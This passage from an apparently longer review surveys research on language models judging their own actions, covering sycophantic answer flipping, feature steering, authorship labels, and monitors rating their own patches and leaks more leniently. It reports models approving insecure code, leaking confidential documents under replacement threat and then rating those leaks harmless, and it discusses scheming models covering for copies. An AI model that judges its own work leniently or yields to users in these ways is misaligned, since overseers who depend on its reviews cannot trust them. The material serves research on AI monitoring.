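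The question, the two answers and the reasoning behind them stayed the same, but more than the setting changed. In the side-by-side version, the model's own answer was no longer in an assistant turn, so nothing marked it as the model's. The prompt also asked for an analysis of both lines of reasoning before the verdict, whereas the conversational prompt asked only for a letter, and a model may do better simply because it can reason before it answers. The user in the conversation asked the model to assess some reasoning and take its own "prior analysis" into account, but never claimed to believe the competing answer, so the difference between the two versions doesn't measure deference to a stated opinion.

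### How much the wording matters

Kim and Khashabi also had the user challenge the models without giving any reasons. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers after a formal request for reassessment that supplied only the competing answer, 43% after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and 76% after "The answer should be C." The gap between the lowest and highest rates is 60 points, compared with 14 points between the conversational and side-by-side versions. The most persuasive wording doesn't contain "I", so removing the first person from a challenge doesn't necessarily weaken it. The models may take "should be" as a correction from someone who knows the answer, or as an instruction.

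*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measured this sensitivity in nine open models, using eight wordings of each item. One dataset consists of posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe something they did and ask readers to judge it. In the selected posts, readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The neutral prompt asks whether "the person" is in the wrong. In a check on part of the data, adding "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here" raised the share of verdicts in the poster's favor by 15.3 percentage points. The added sentence doesn't change the facts in the post, but it identifies the poster as the user and also asks for a particular verdict, so some models may simply have complied with the request.

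The effect was larger for statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, such as a claim to know why a partner behaved badly. Asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 points, while asking the model to judge independently lowered it by 19.6. Paraphrases of both requests had effects of similar size. Here too, the request for reassurance presents the statement as the user's, while the neutral prompt leaves its source unspecified.

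Huang and colleagues measure a model's instability by comparing its verdicts on the same item under every pair of wordings. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so if one verdict differs from the other seven, 7 pairs disagree and the item scores 7/28, or 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on the statements, about what it would score if one wording in eight had reversed its verdict on nearly every statement. Its 50% agreement rate under the neutral wording does not measure this instability.

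The Andrew prompt and the side-by-side prompt both differ from their baselines by more words than most of these variants do, and the experimenters tested only one version of each per setting. They would need to test several paraphrases of both the prompts and their baselines to attribute an effect to the new name or the new setting.

### Steering the model instead of rewording the prompt

Another way to avoid this problem is to change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether models are sycophantic because they treat their output as addressed to someone. They call this quality addressivity, a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin.

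They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features related to addressivity, they compared pairs of prompts with the same content. One pair contrasted the model's own chat format with unfamiliar formats. Another contrasted instructions such as "Respond to what the user says" with "Continue the following text", and a third contrasted "I think the answer is B" with "My friend thinks the answer is B". For each contrast they picked the feature that was most characteristic of each side. They then added that feature's direction to the hidden state while the model answered:

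new state = old state + strength × direction

Each cell gives the results after steering away from being addressed, without steering, and after steering toward being addressed, in that order. The first results column shows the flip rate when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The second shows the share of unsupported assumptions that the model accepts, and the third shows the number of turns it holds its side in SYCON's debates.

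| Model and contrast | Flip rate (%) | Assumptions accepted (%) | Debate turns held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat format | 73 / 75 / 77 | 75 / 82 / 90 | 3.73 / 3.18 / 2.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction | 74 / 75 / 85 | 75 / 82 / 91 | 3.76 / 3.18 / 2.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, "I" or "my friend" | 73 / 75 / 77 | 75 / 82 / 90 | 3.95 / 3.18 / 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat format | 71 / 72 / 77 | 82 / 89 / 96 | 3.86 / 2.77 / 2.63 |
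| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 67 / 72 / 75 | 80 / 89 / 98 | 3.46 / 2.77 / 2.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "I" or "my friend" | 69 / 72 / 77 | 82 / 89 / 96 | 3.49 / 2.77 / 2.63 |

Every result moves in the predicted direction, but some of the changes mean little because steering with randomly chosen features changed the results as much. On samples of 100 questions, random features produced average flip rates of 72% to 77% in Gemma and 70% to 74% in Llama. Most of the reductions from steering away fall within those ranges, but Gemma's rise to 85% is well above them. In Llama's debates, one set of random features lowered the number of turns held from 3.35 to 2.22, a larger drop than any addressivity feature caused. The results for unsupported assumptions are firmer, since random features left acceptance at 80% to 85% in Gemma and 85% to 87% in Llama.

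This experiment keeps the user's words fixed, which none of the prompt comparisons could do completely, but it is less clear what the steering changes. In Llama, the same feature was the most characteristic of both the familiar chat format and the first-person opinions, so it can't represent only who holds the opinion. This overlap is also why two of Llama's results are identical.

Sun and colleagues also steered each chat model and its base model with the same feature, then asked for verdicts on the Reddit posts. Steering toward being addressed raised the share of verdicts in the poster's favor by 37 points in the Llama chat model and 20 in its base model. In Gemma, the increases were 8 points for the chat model and less than 1 for the base model. The base models identified whom a speaker in a group chat was addressing about as well as the chat models did. Sun and colleagues conclude that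 later training strengthens a link between having an addressee and siding with that person.

They then trained two Gemma base models to chat with the role label "John" in place of "user", and tested them with John and with five other names. The larger model abandoned 55% of its correct answers when John challenged it and 54% when the others did. The training had taught the model to defer to whoever was in the user's role, even under a name not used for that role in training.

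## Experiments that show a model its own action as a user's message

Kim and Khashabi moved a model's answer out of the model's own turn, but they also changed what the prompt asked for. Khullar and colleagues ran a more direct test, presenting the same action either in the model's own turn or in a user's message and asking for the same kind of rating each time. In the dispute over the edited tests, this is like asking the agent about its edits in the original conversation, then pasting the log into a new one and asking again.

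### One action in three places

The table recalls the three formats, with the prompts for rating a patch's correctness:

| Format | Where the patch stands | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | In the response that also contains the rating | Write a patch, then rate "your patch" |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant message | Rate "the above patch" |
| Baseline | In a user's message in a new conversation | Rate "a proposed code patch" |

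All three prompts used the same ten-point scale, on which 1 or 2 meant a fundamentally wrong patch and 9 or 10 a patch that should pass every test. The prompts differed slightly in wording as well as in placement, since only the baseline called the patch "proposed". To see whether such details mattered, the team also tried baseline prompts that asked the model to judge "fairly" or "objectively", or that credited the patch to another model, but the ratings changed little.

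The team separately varied who had generated the action. The runs that placed another author's patch in the judge's own turn matter most for interpreting the results, because the judge reviewed a patch that was presented as its own but that it had not written.

### What the models judged

Khullar and colleagues give the number of models as ten but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google; and GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of the open-weight GPT-OSS from OpenAI.

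In the code correctness task, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Each problem comes with tests that a correct patch must pass, so correctness can be measured objectively. The team chose problems that an older, weaker model had failed to solve, which made plausible but wrong patches more likely.

The code risk task used the same projects, but the experimenters planted misleading instructions in them to induce models to write insecure code. They kept only the resulting insecure patches. Models then rated each patch's security risk or recommended whether to approve it. Because every patch was insecure, the task can show whether models are lenient toward insecure code, but not whether they can still distinguish it from secure code.

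Two tasks involved agents that use a computer. One had 200 written scenarios, half about scam emails and the rest about situations such as malware pop-ups and harmless system notices. The experimenters supplied the actions, so the scenarios were entirely off-policy. In the other task, a model played a corporate email assistant that was threatened with replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models rated leaks that they had committed themselves. The experimenters also used simpler material, including multiple-choice questions and writing about ethical dilemmas.

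### Failing patches gain the most

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 for separating patches that passed the tests from those that failed. The AUROC was 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means GPT-5 misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in the fresh conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

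The decline came from the failing patches. When patches appeared as GPT-5's own, its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of passing ones. This narrowed the gap between good and bad work, much as in the earlier example of the honest and dishonest logs. An operator could correct a uniform two-point rise by raising the acceptance threshold two points, but changing the threshold can't restore a narrowed gap.

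A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 is serious for anyone who relies on the ratings to block bad code. Suppose that the ratings of passing and failing patches each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The two averages are then about 3.3 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.99, but only 1.7 apart at 0.89. An operator who sets the threshold to accept 95% of passing patches would also accept about 5% of failing patches at 0.99 and 46% at 0.89. These figures are rough, because ratings on a ten-point scale will not follow bell curves exactly.

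Khullar and colleagues do not establish why the inflation is concentrated on bad work. The rating scale may be part of the reason, since a patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point. The model may also overlook flaws when a patch appears as its own, which would hardly change the rating of a correct patch because it has few flaws. Either explanation would produce this pattern even if the model had no special tendency to excuse failure.

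### Approvals, reversals and longer reasoning

In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the prompt implied that the patch was their own. The ratio does not show how often they approved unsafe patches, because a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but in the computer-use tasks, reversals toward leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals toward severity. Random variation in a model's answers will produce a few reversals, but it should produce them about equally often in both directions.

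Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that this may be because replays omit the original reasoning, and the more they omit, the less on-policy they are.

The approvals resemble what safety researchers fear from scheming models, which would secretly pursue their own goals and might cover for other copies of themselves. Khullar and colleagues think these models were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that such leniency is not decisive evidence of scheming, and that a developer can't rule out the leniency just by ruling out scheming.

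### Essays and multiple-choice questions

The results on simpler material are less consistent. Most of the detail is in *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 workshop version of the research. According to its summary table, when the prompt implied that a model had written a text about an ethical dilemma, models rated the text less harmful than at baseline in 48% of cases and more harmful in 27% in the same-turn format, compared with 57% and 15% in the previous-turn format. The paper's main text gives much lower rates of leniency, about a quarter and a third.

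Both versions of the research also rank ten models by how much their average harmfulness rating of these texts changed, from a rise of 0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to a fall of 2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. They label rises as bias in the model's own favor and falls as self-criticism, which would make seven of the ten models self-critical. But a lower harmfulness rating is normally more lenient. Either most models were harsher on themselves in this task, contrary to the stated finding, or the labels are reversed.

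The multiple-choice task controlled for the possibility that a model may rate an option higher just because it already appears in the conversation as the answer, whoever chose it. Models rated every option, chose one and rated them all again. The experimenters compared the chosen option with others they had inserted as the answer, and counted a model as favoring its own decision only if its real choice rose more than the inserted ones. Models rated their chosen answer as more correct afterwards in 65% of cases and as less correct in 30%. They also became highly confident in their answers to 1,000 invented questions that had no right answer, so knowledge could not have justified the increase.

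### The model's own patches and other models' patches

The follow-up format could make any judge more lenient, perhaps because judges scrutinize "the above patch" less than "a proposed code patch". If so, ratings should rise by about the same amount whoever wrote the patch. To test this, Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own patches and those of every other model. The change from baseline to previous turn was largest when the judge had written the patch itself, and it often disappeared when another model had. The same pattern appeared for code risk and for stories about ethical dilemmas, with exceptions for some models.

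This is good evidence that the effect in code isn't only due to wording, because the words are the same for every author. It suggests that the model responds to something about its own text. The text alone isn't enough to explain the effect, though, because the model rated the same patch more strictly in a user's message.

The paper's descriptions of these runs don't fully agree. According to the methods section, the experimenters inserted the other model's patch into the judge's own turn. According to an appendix, they told the judge that a different model had produced the patch. If the appendix is right, the bias may have disappeared because the prompt told the judge the patch wasn't its own, and the comparison would reveal little about recognition. The main text and the description of the central results both support the methods section's version.

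The AUROC figures are weaker evidence on this point than the comparison across pairs of models, because they compare different judges on patches by the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, whereas GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been less affected by the format.

The gap still matters to developers, who often test a monitor (a model that checks an agent's actions) off-policy, on a fixed collection of actions it did not take itself. In these tests, a follow-up question can appear to work as well as a fresh conversation. It also takes less computation, because the service can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The monitor's performance may then drop in use, when it judges actions it has just taken. Khullar and colleagues advise developers who use follow-up questions not to rely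 mainly on off-policy tests, and note that moving the action into a new context avoids the failure fairly easily.

### Computer use complicates the explanation

The bias also appeared in the computer-use scenarios, where the actions came from the experimenters, so it does not depend entirely on a model recognizing its own text. In the workshop version, models rated the risk of 65 dangerous actions, such as clicking a link in a scam email. The average rating fell from 82 out of 100 at baseline to 61 when the action appeared in a previous turn, and by 15.6 points in the same-turn format. The text of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* calls the same-turn effect the strongest, but the average fell more in the previous-turn format.

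One possible explanation is that a click on a given link looks the same whichever model made it, so the model may accept the conversation's implication that the click was its own. A patch has many lines in which a model could detect an unfamiliar style. This explanation would fit the results for code, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Two features of the design could also have produced some of the drop. The baseline asks about an action the model might take, while the other formats ask about one it has already taken. A model could reasonably lower its estimate of the danger after clicking a link with no bad result. The experimenters also left out cases where a model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one. Those models may have been the most critical of the action, so omitting them could make the remaining ratings look more lenient. And because no model generated any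 of these actions, there is no on-policy comparison, as there is for code, that could rule out an effect of wording.

The computer-use result, a drop of 20 points, is therefore more ambiguous than the result for code. But it still means we can't safely assume that a model will judge an inserted action as strictly as one in a user's message.

### Placement matters more than a stated author

Khullar and colleagues also left unsafe patches in a user's message and changed only whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as their author. Each judge's average risk ratings typically differed by at most 0.5 points on a ten-point scale across these descriptions. Ratings fell much further when the patch appeared in the turn of the model that had written it.

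In these tests, where the action appeared in the conversation mattered far more than an explicit statement of who took it. An evaluator who leaves the log of the edited tests in the agent's own turns and adds "judge this as if another AI had done it" may therefore remove little of the bias, although the experiment did not include that exact prompt. The evidence instead supports moving the log to a user's message in a new conversation. Labels can still bias judgments, though. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges score identical work higher when a label credits it to them.

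Research on how models process text offers a possible reason why placement and authorship combine in this way. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read different replies. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the entropy H is zero when the model is certain. Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of four other models, and the gap was largest when the replies were in an assistant turn. Its base model showed no such gap. When the researchers repeated the comparison with five chat models, each had its lowest entropy on its own text.

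A chat model therefore processes its own writing differently even when nothing identifies the author, and the difference is largest in the assistant turn. Khullar's ratings also combine familiar text with a familiar position. But Asvin G. and Lindsey did not ask for verdicts, so any link between lower entropy and more lenient ratings is a guess.

### Leniency without the format, and the effect of repetition

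In an online discussion of Khullar's paper, a reader asked whether models were easier on their own actions than on other models' actions. The reader was interested in the previous-turn format because confession training, which teaches models to report their own misconduct, uses it. Simply comparing a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of others' work could mislead, because some models do better work and some judges are stricter. The reader proposed a comparison that removes both differences. If S(A, B) is the average suspicion that judge A assigns to the actions of model B, then:

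leniency toward oneself = [S(A, B) + S(B, A)] / 2 − [S(A, A) + S(B, B)] / 2

Each judge and each author appears once in both brackets, so a strict judge or a careless author affects the two averages equally.

The team replied with the ratings for every pair of models rather than this calculation. Models were systematically lenient toward their own patches in the previous-turn format but showed little such leniency in fresh conversations, and the reader accepted this as a yes. The result strengthens the case for re-presenting a transcript, because it suggests that when a model's own code appears in a user's message, the model can judge it about as strictly as another model's code. The reader also noticed that most judges seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and asked whether the judges' ratings were very informative. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 doesn't answer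 this, since it measures how well GPT-5 ranked its own patches against each other, not how judges compare patches from different models.

Another reader wondered how much of the bias came from the model seeing the same content twice, and how much from the process that had led to it. The team did not answer. Repetition alone cannot explain the results for code, because it should also inflate the ratings of other models' patches, and the published correctness prompt for the previous-turn format contains the patch only once. The effect of the process is less clear, because the baseline removes both the model's earlier work on the problem and the implication that it wrote the patch.

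Evidence on repetition also comes from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, who planted a wrong claim in an agent's reasoning, such as a mistake in multiplication. They kept the tasks in which the agent let the claim pass, then asked it to check its work. In some runs, they first added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory supplied by the system. The table shows how often three models then explicitly rejected a wrong claim in arithmetic:

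| Model | Claim only in the model's reasoning | Copy in a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |

When the experimenters instead put the second copy in the agent's own reasoning, corrections rose by only 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Repetition therefore had little effect, and if anything made the agent more critical. As in the computer-use scenarios, the placement of the disputed content had an effect even though the model had not generated it.

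However, a copied claim also shows the agent which line to examine. For Qwen2.5 72B, enclosing the copy in tags that named no source raised the correction rate by 23 points, almost as much as the 27 points from putting it in a user's message. The memory entry raised it by 53 points. For each comparison, the experimenters chose 30 tasks on which the agent had failed to correct itself, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Moving the claim also had little effect on the agents' final answers. They had often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake, so the placement mainly affected whether they pointed it out. This still matters when a model judges conduct, because its verdict is useful only if it states what went wrong.

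### Newer models

Evidence from newer models is indirect. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them either in the original session or in a fresh one that contained only the finished work. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real errors with the share of real errors found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there.

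The fresh session's advantage over the second review was statistically significant, but its advantage over the first was not. The first version of the paper had reported that a fresh session also beat a single review. Song later excluded one run of single reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and the difference was then no longer significant. The data do not show that a fresh session improves on one ordinary self-review. They also don't contradict Khullar's results. Song planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, and Khullar's team usually found a much weaker bias with off-policy code.

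Newer models may also be better at noticing that an assistant turn is not theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted statements that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as its preference between independent and big-budget games. When asked whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, with no false positives. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original turns from replaced ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Models rarely mentioned a replacement unless asked, but they sometimes returned to their usual preference without comment.

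This supports Khullar's explanation for the weak off-policy effect in code, since a model that treats an inserted patch as someone else's has no reason to defend it. It also makes the previous-turn format less reliable for experiments on recent models. If an experimenter inserts another author's misconduct into an assistant turn and the model judges it harshly, the experimenter cannot tell whether the model judges its own actions strictly or does not see the action as its own. In conversations that contained inserted misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 denied authorship 88% of the time. The denials were usually correct, but the experimenters had no genuine misconduct by the model, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny its own.

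Whether a model recognizes a transcript as its own depends on more than whether it wrote it. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to identify their successful coding runs as their own than their failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 said nearly all the coding runs were not its own, including most of its successes. If GPT-5 also tended to disown failures, simple recognition would not explain well why its failing patches gained the most. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also found that a hidden formatting tag, added accidentally by their software, changed how often models identified a turn as their own. An experimenter who replays a transcript could introduce a similar clue without noticing.

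The newest model in Khullar's study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the size of the bias in current models is unknown. In most of the tasks, a model took one action and rated it, whereas an agent may now work through hundreds of steps before anyone asks about one of them. Software often replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary, and Khullar's team did not test whether a model still favors an action it knows only from a summary. They also had few cases in which a model committed serious misconduct of its own accord, because the unsafe patches came from planted instructions and the leaks came from a scenario that pressured the model.

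## Experiments that change only the stated author

When Khullar and colleagues left a patch in a user's message and changed only its stated author, the ratings barely changed. But other researchers, using similar labels on other material, found that a few words about authorship consistently shift a model's verdict. To run this kind of experiment in the dispute over the edited tests, someone would paste the same log into several fresh conversations and call it "your own work" in one, "another AI's work" in another and "a log" in a third.

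### Selections with no writing style

The effect of a label is hard to isolate when models judge text, because a model may respond to its own style regardless of the label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, avoids most of this problem by giving the judges no model-written text. The experimenters started with 200 ready-made sentences, each of which constrained a story by describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The resulting 300 selections differ in which constraints they include, but the wording of each constraint is fixed.

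A simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, could still identify the model that made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have recognized its own selections in principle, though they gave it much less evidence than prose would.

The same ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give one another meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). In the first experiment, the prompt did not say who had made the selection. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models', and the gap reached 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi may simply have chosen well.

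To separate these explanations, the team used a regression to estimate how many points a judge added when the selection was its own. The regression accounted for how strict each judge was, how well each model selected, and differences between individual selections. The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges but 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their ratings for every quality on two adjacent scores. A judge that uses such a narrow range can appear to favor itself merely because it doesn't mark down its own weak selections as other judges do.

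Leaving out two judges is open to objection, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ from judge to judge. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. This is evidence against a preference that all the models share, but some models may still have one.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

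The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the team paired one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost identically without a label. The two ratings had to be within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each quality. Each judge had 40 such pairs. It saw every selection on its own, three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with the label "another language model", so half the labels were false. The average scores were:

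| Who really made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

A second regression splits this pattern into three parts. The label "your own selection" adds 0.43 points, true authorship adds 0.02, and the combination of the two subtracts 0.01. Added to the 4.48 in the bottom right cell, these give the 4.92 in the top left. Only the label's effect was larger than chance would explain.

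The finding that the true source made no difference is weak evidence, because the team deliberately paired selections that the judge rated alike, which should produce a difference near zero. If a judge had favored its own selections even without labels, the matching would have paired them with better selections by other models, and the difference would still have been near zero. Chae and colleagues therefore treat this result as a check on the matching. The 0.01 is more informative, because it means that false labels moved the scores about as much as true ones, so the scores provide no evidence that the judges recognized the false labels.

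The label had the largest effects on dimensionality (0.57 points) and originality (0.53), and smaller ones on tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

### Calling work another model's is not neutral

A gap of 0.43 points could arise because one label raises scores, because the other lowers them, or both. To find out, the team compared each judge's labeled ratings with its ratings of the same selections in the first experiment, when there was no label. The table shows the average change in points:

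| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
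| Average | +0.15 | −0.28 |

Eight of the ten judges gave significantly lower scores with the label "another language model" than with no label. Scores from the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not change reliably. On average, the drop under "another language model" accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the labels.

Comparing a model's verdict on "your log" with its verdict on "another AI's log" may overstate its leniency toward itself. If the story results carry over to judgments of conduct, the difference between the two verdicts would be nearly three times the amount by which the model raises its rating for its own work. For GPT-5.5, the entire difference would come from harshness toward the other model. Leaving the author unnamed avoids adding that harshness.

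An unlabeled rating isn't necessarily correct, since nobody knows how original a set of story constraints really is. The published example with a label also explains that the selection was meant for writing a single fictional narrative, which the unlabeled prompt does not mention. This difference could have shifted scores under both labels, and might be why Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell under both. It should not affect the 0.43-point gap between the two labels.

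The label "another language model" implies both that the judge did not make the selection and that an AI did. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found that both people and model judges trust the same information more when it is labeled as coming from a human than from an AI. A judge might assume that a person made an unlabeled selection, so part of the drop could be a penalty for AI work in general. Chae's team could have measured this penalty by adding a third label that attributed the selection to a person.

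### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled experiment with research proposals, which are closer to ordinary work. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges first scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without labels. The team then formed 85 pairs of proposals with similar overall scores and added the labels.

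Labeling work as the judge model's own rather than another model's raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label had no reliable effect on expected effectiveness. As before, neither the true author nor the interaction between true author and label had a significant effect.

The models therefore rated a proposal as more novel and exciting, but harder to carry out, when they were told it was theirs. The feasibility result is less certain than the others, because a difference that large would occur about 1.6% of the time if the label had no effect, and the team tested five scores. If it holds, changing the label raises some scores and lowers others. For the proposals, the team reports only the difference between the two labels, so this replication can't confirm that the label "another language model" lowers scores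 relative to no label.

### Real model names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names as labels. GPT-4o (labeled "ChatGPT"), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models picked the best post for each title, first without names, then with the correct names and with two sets of wrong names.

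Changing the name on the same posts had a large effect on how often each model picked its own. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% when they were labeled as Claude's, 54% when they were labeled as ChatGPT's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without names and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's, but only 11% when they were correctly labeled as Gemini's.

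Saraf and colleagues write that, with one set of wrong names, judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own, but the figures for that set don't support this. Gemini's 51% was for posts labeled as Claude's, and Claude's 54% was for posts labeled as ChatGPT's. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the name "Claude" helped a post because of its good reputation and "Gemini" hurt it because of its bad one, even when Gemini was the judge.

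The share of votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points, but separate ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness shifted by at most 12. Much of this difference is probably because each vote picks a single winner. If three posts are about equally good, a small change in how a judge sees one can change which comes first. The sample was only 30 posts, so the exact percentages may not generalize.

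Chae's team avoided reputation effects by not naming any model. An evaluator who attributes a log to a particular rival model would reintroduce those effects.

### Labels on arguments and earlier answers

A label can also affect whether a model changes its mind. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, first instructed seven models to argue for wrong answers to MMLU questions, in arguments of one to ten sentences. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the user's next message presented its earlier argument for a wrong answer. In one version, the argument was anonymous. In the other, a note added that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question. The table shows how often the models abandoned their correct answers:

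| Model | Anonymous argument | Labeled as the model's own | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | 7.1 |

The label increased the flip rate for every model, but much of the average increase came from the two smaller Qwen models. The median increase was 4.6 points. Nikeghbal and colleagues observe that models starting near the top or bottom of the range changed least. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no room to rise, but starting rates don't explain why GPT-5.1 rose by 7 points and Gemma by less than 1, since the two started at nearly the same rate.

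In this experiment, the model gave more weight to an argument against its current answer when a note labeled the argument as its own work. Some of this may be reasonable, because the note suggests that the model answered the same question differently in another session, and if both sessions were equally reliable, neither answer would deserve more trust. But the note omits that the experimenters had ordered the model to defend the wrong answer. A model that believed the note would have been misled about the strength of the evidence, so yielding would not show that it irrationally prefers its own work.

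The team also didn't test a version that credited the argument to another model. Any named source might have made the argument more persuasive, as the preference for sourced information in *Whose Facts Win?* suggests. The team did show the models anonymous arguments written by other models. For ten-sentence arguments, the average flip rate was 48.6% when another model had written the argument and 50.2% when the model had written it itself. Some models yielded more to their own arguments and others less. The stated author thus had a more consistent effect than the true one, although this comparison also depends on how well each model argues.

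The flip rate, averaged over models and both versions, ranged from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. An argument may therefore easily overturn a model's verdict on conduct, regardless of the label.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared a model's own answer with one credited to another model. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, usually after adding advice from a fictitious second model. The second time, they either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

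In another experiment, the team told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. The rate was then 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model keeps an answer only if it treats the answer as its own. This resembles Henkel and Mather's finding about people's memories of their choices.

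However, this experiment may not isolate the label's effect. In the original version, Gemma's answer appeared in the model's own turn and the user's message called it "your original answer", so placement and label both marked it as Gemma's. If the answer stayed in that turn when the team credited it to another model, the new label canceled a large effect of placement, which would mean that labels have a far larger effect than Khullar's results suggest. If the team moved the answer, the new placement could explain the change.

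### Labels can also favor the other model

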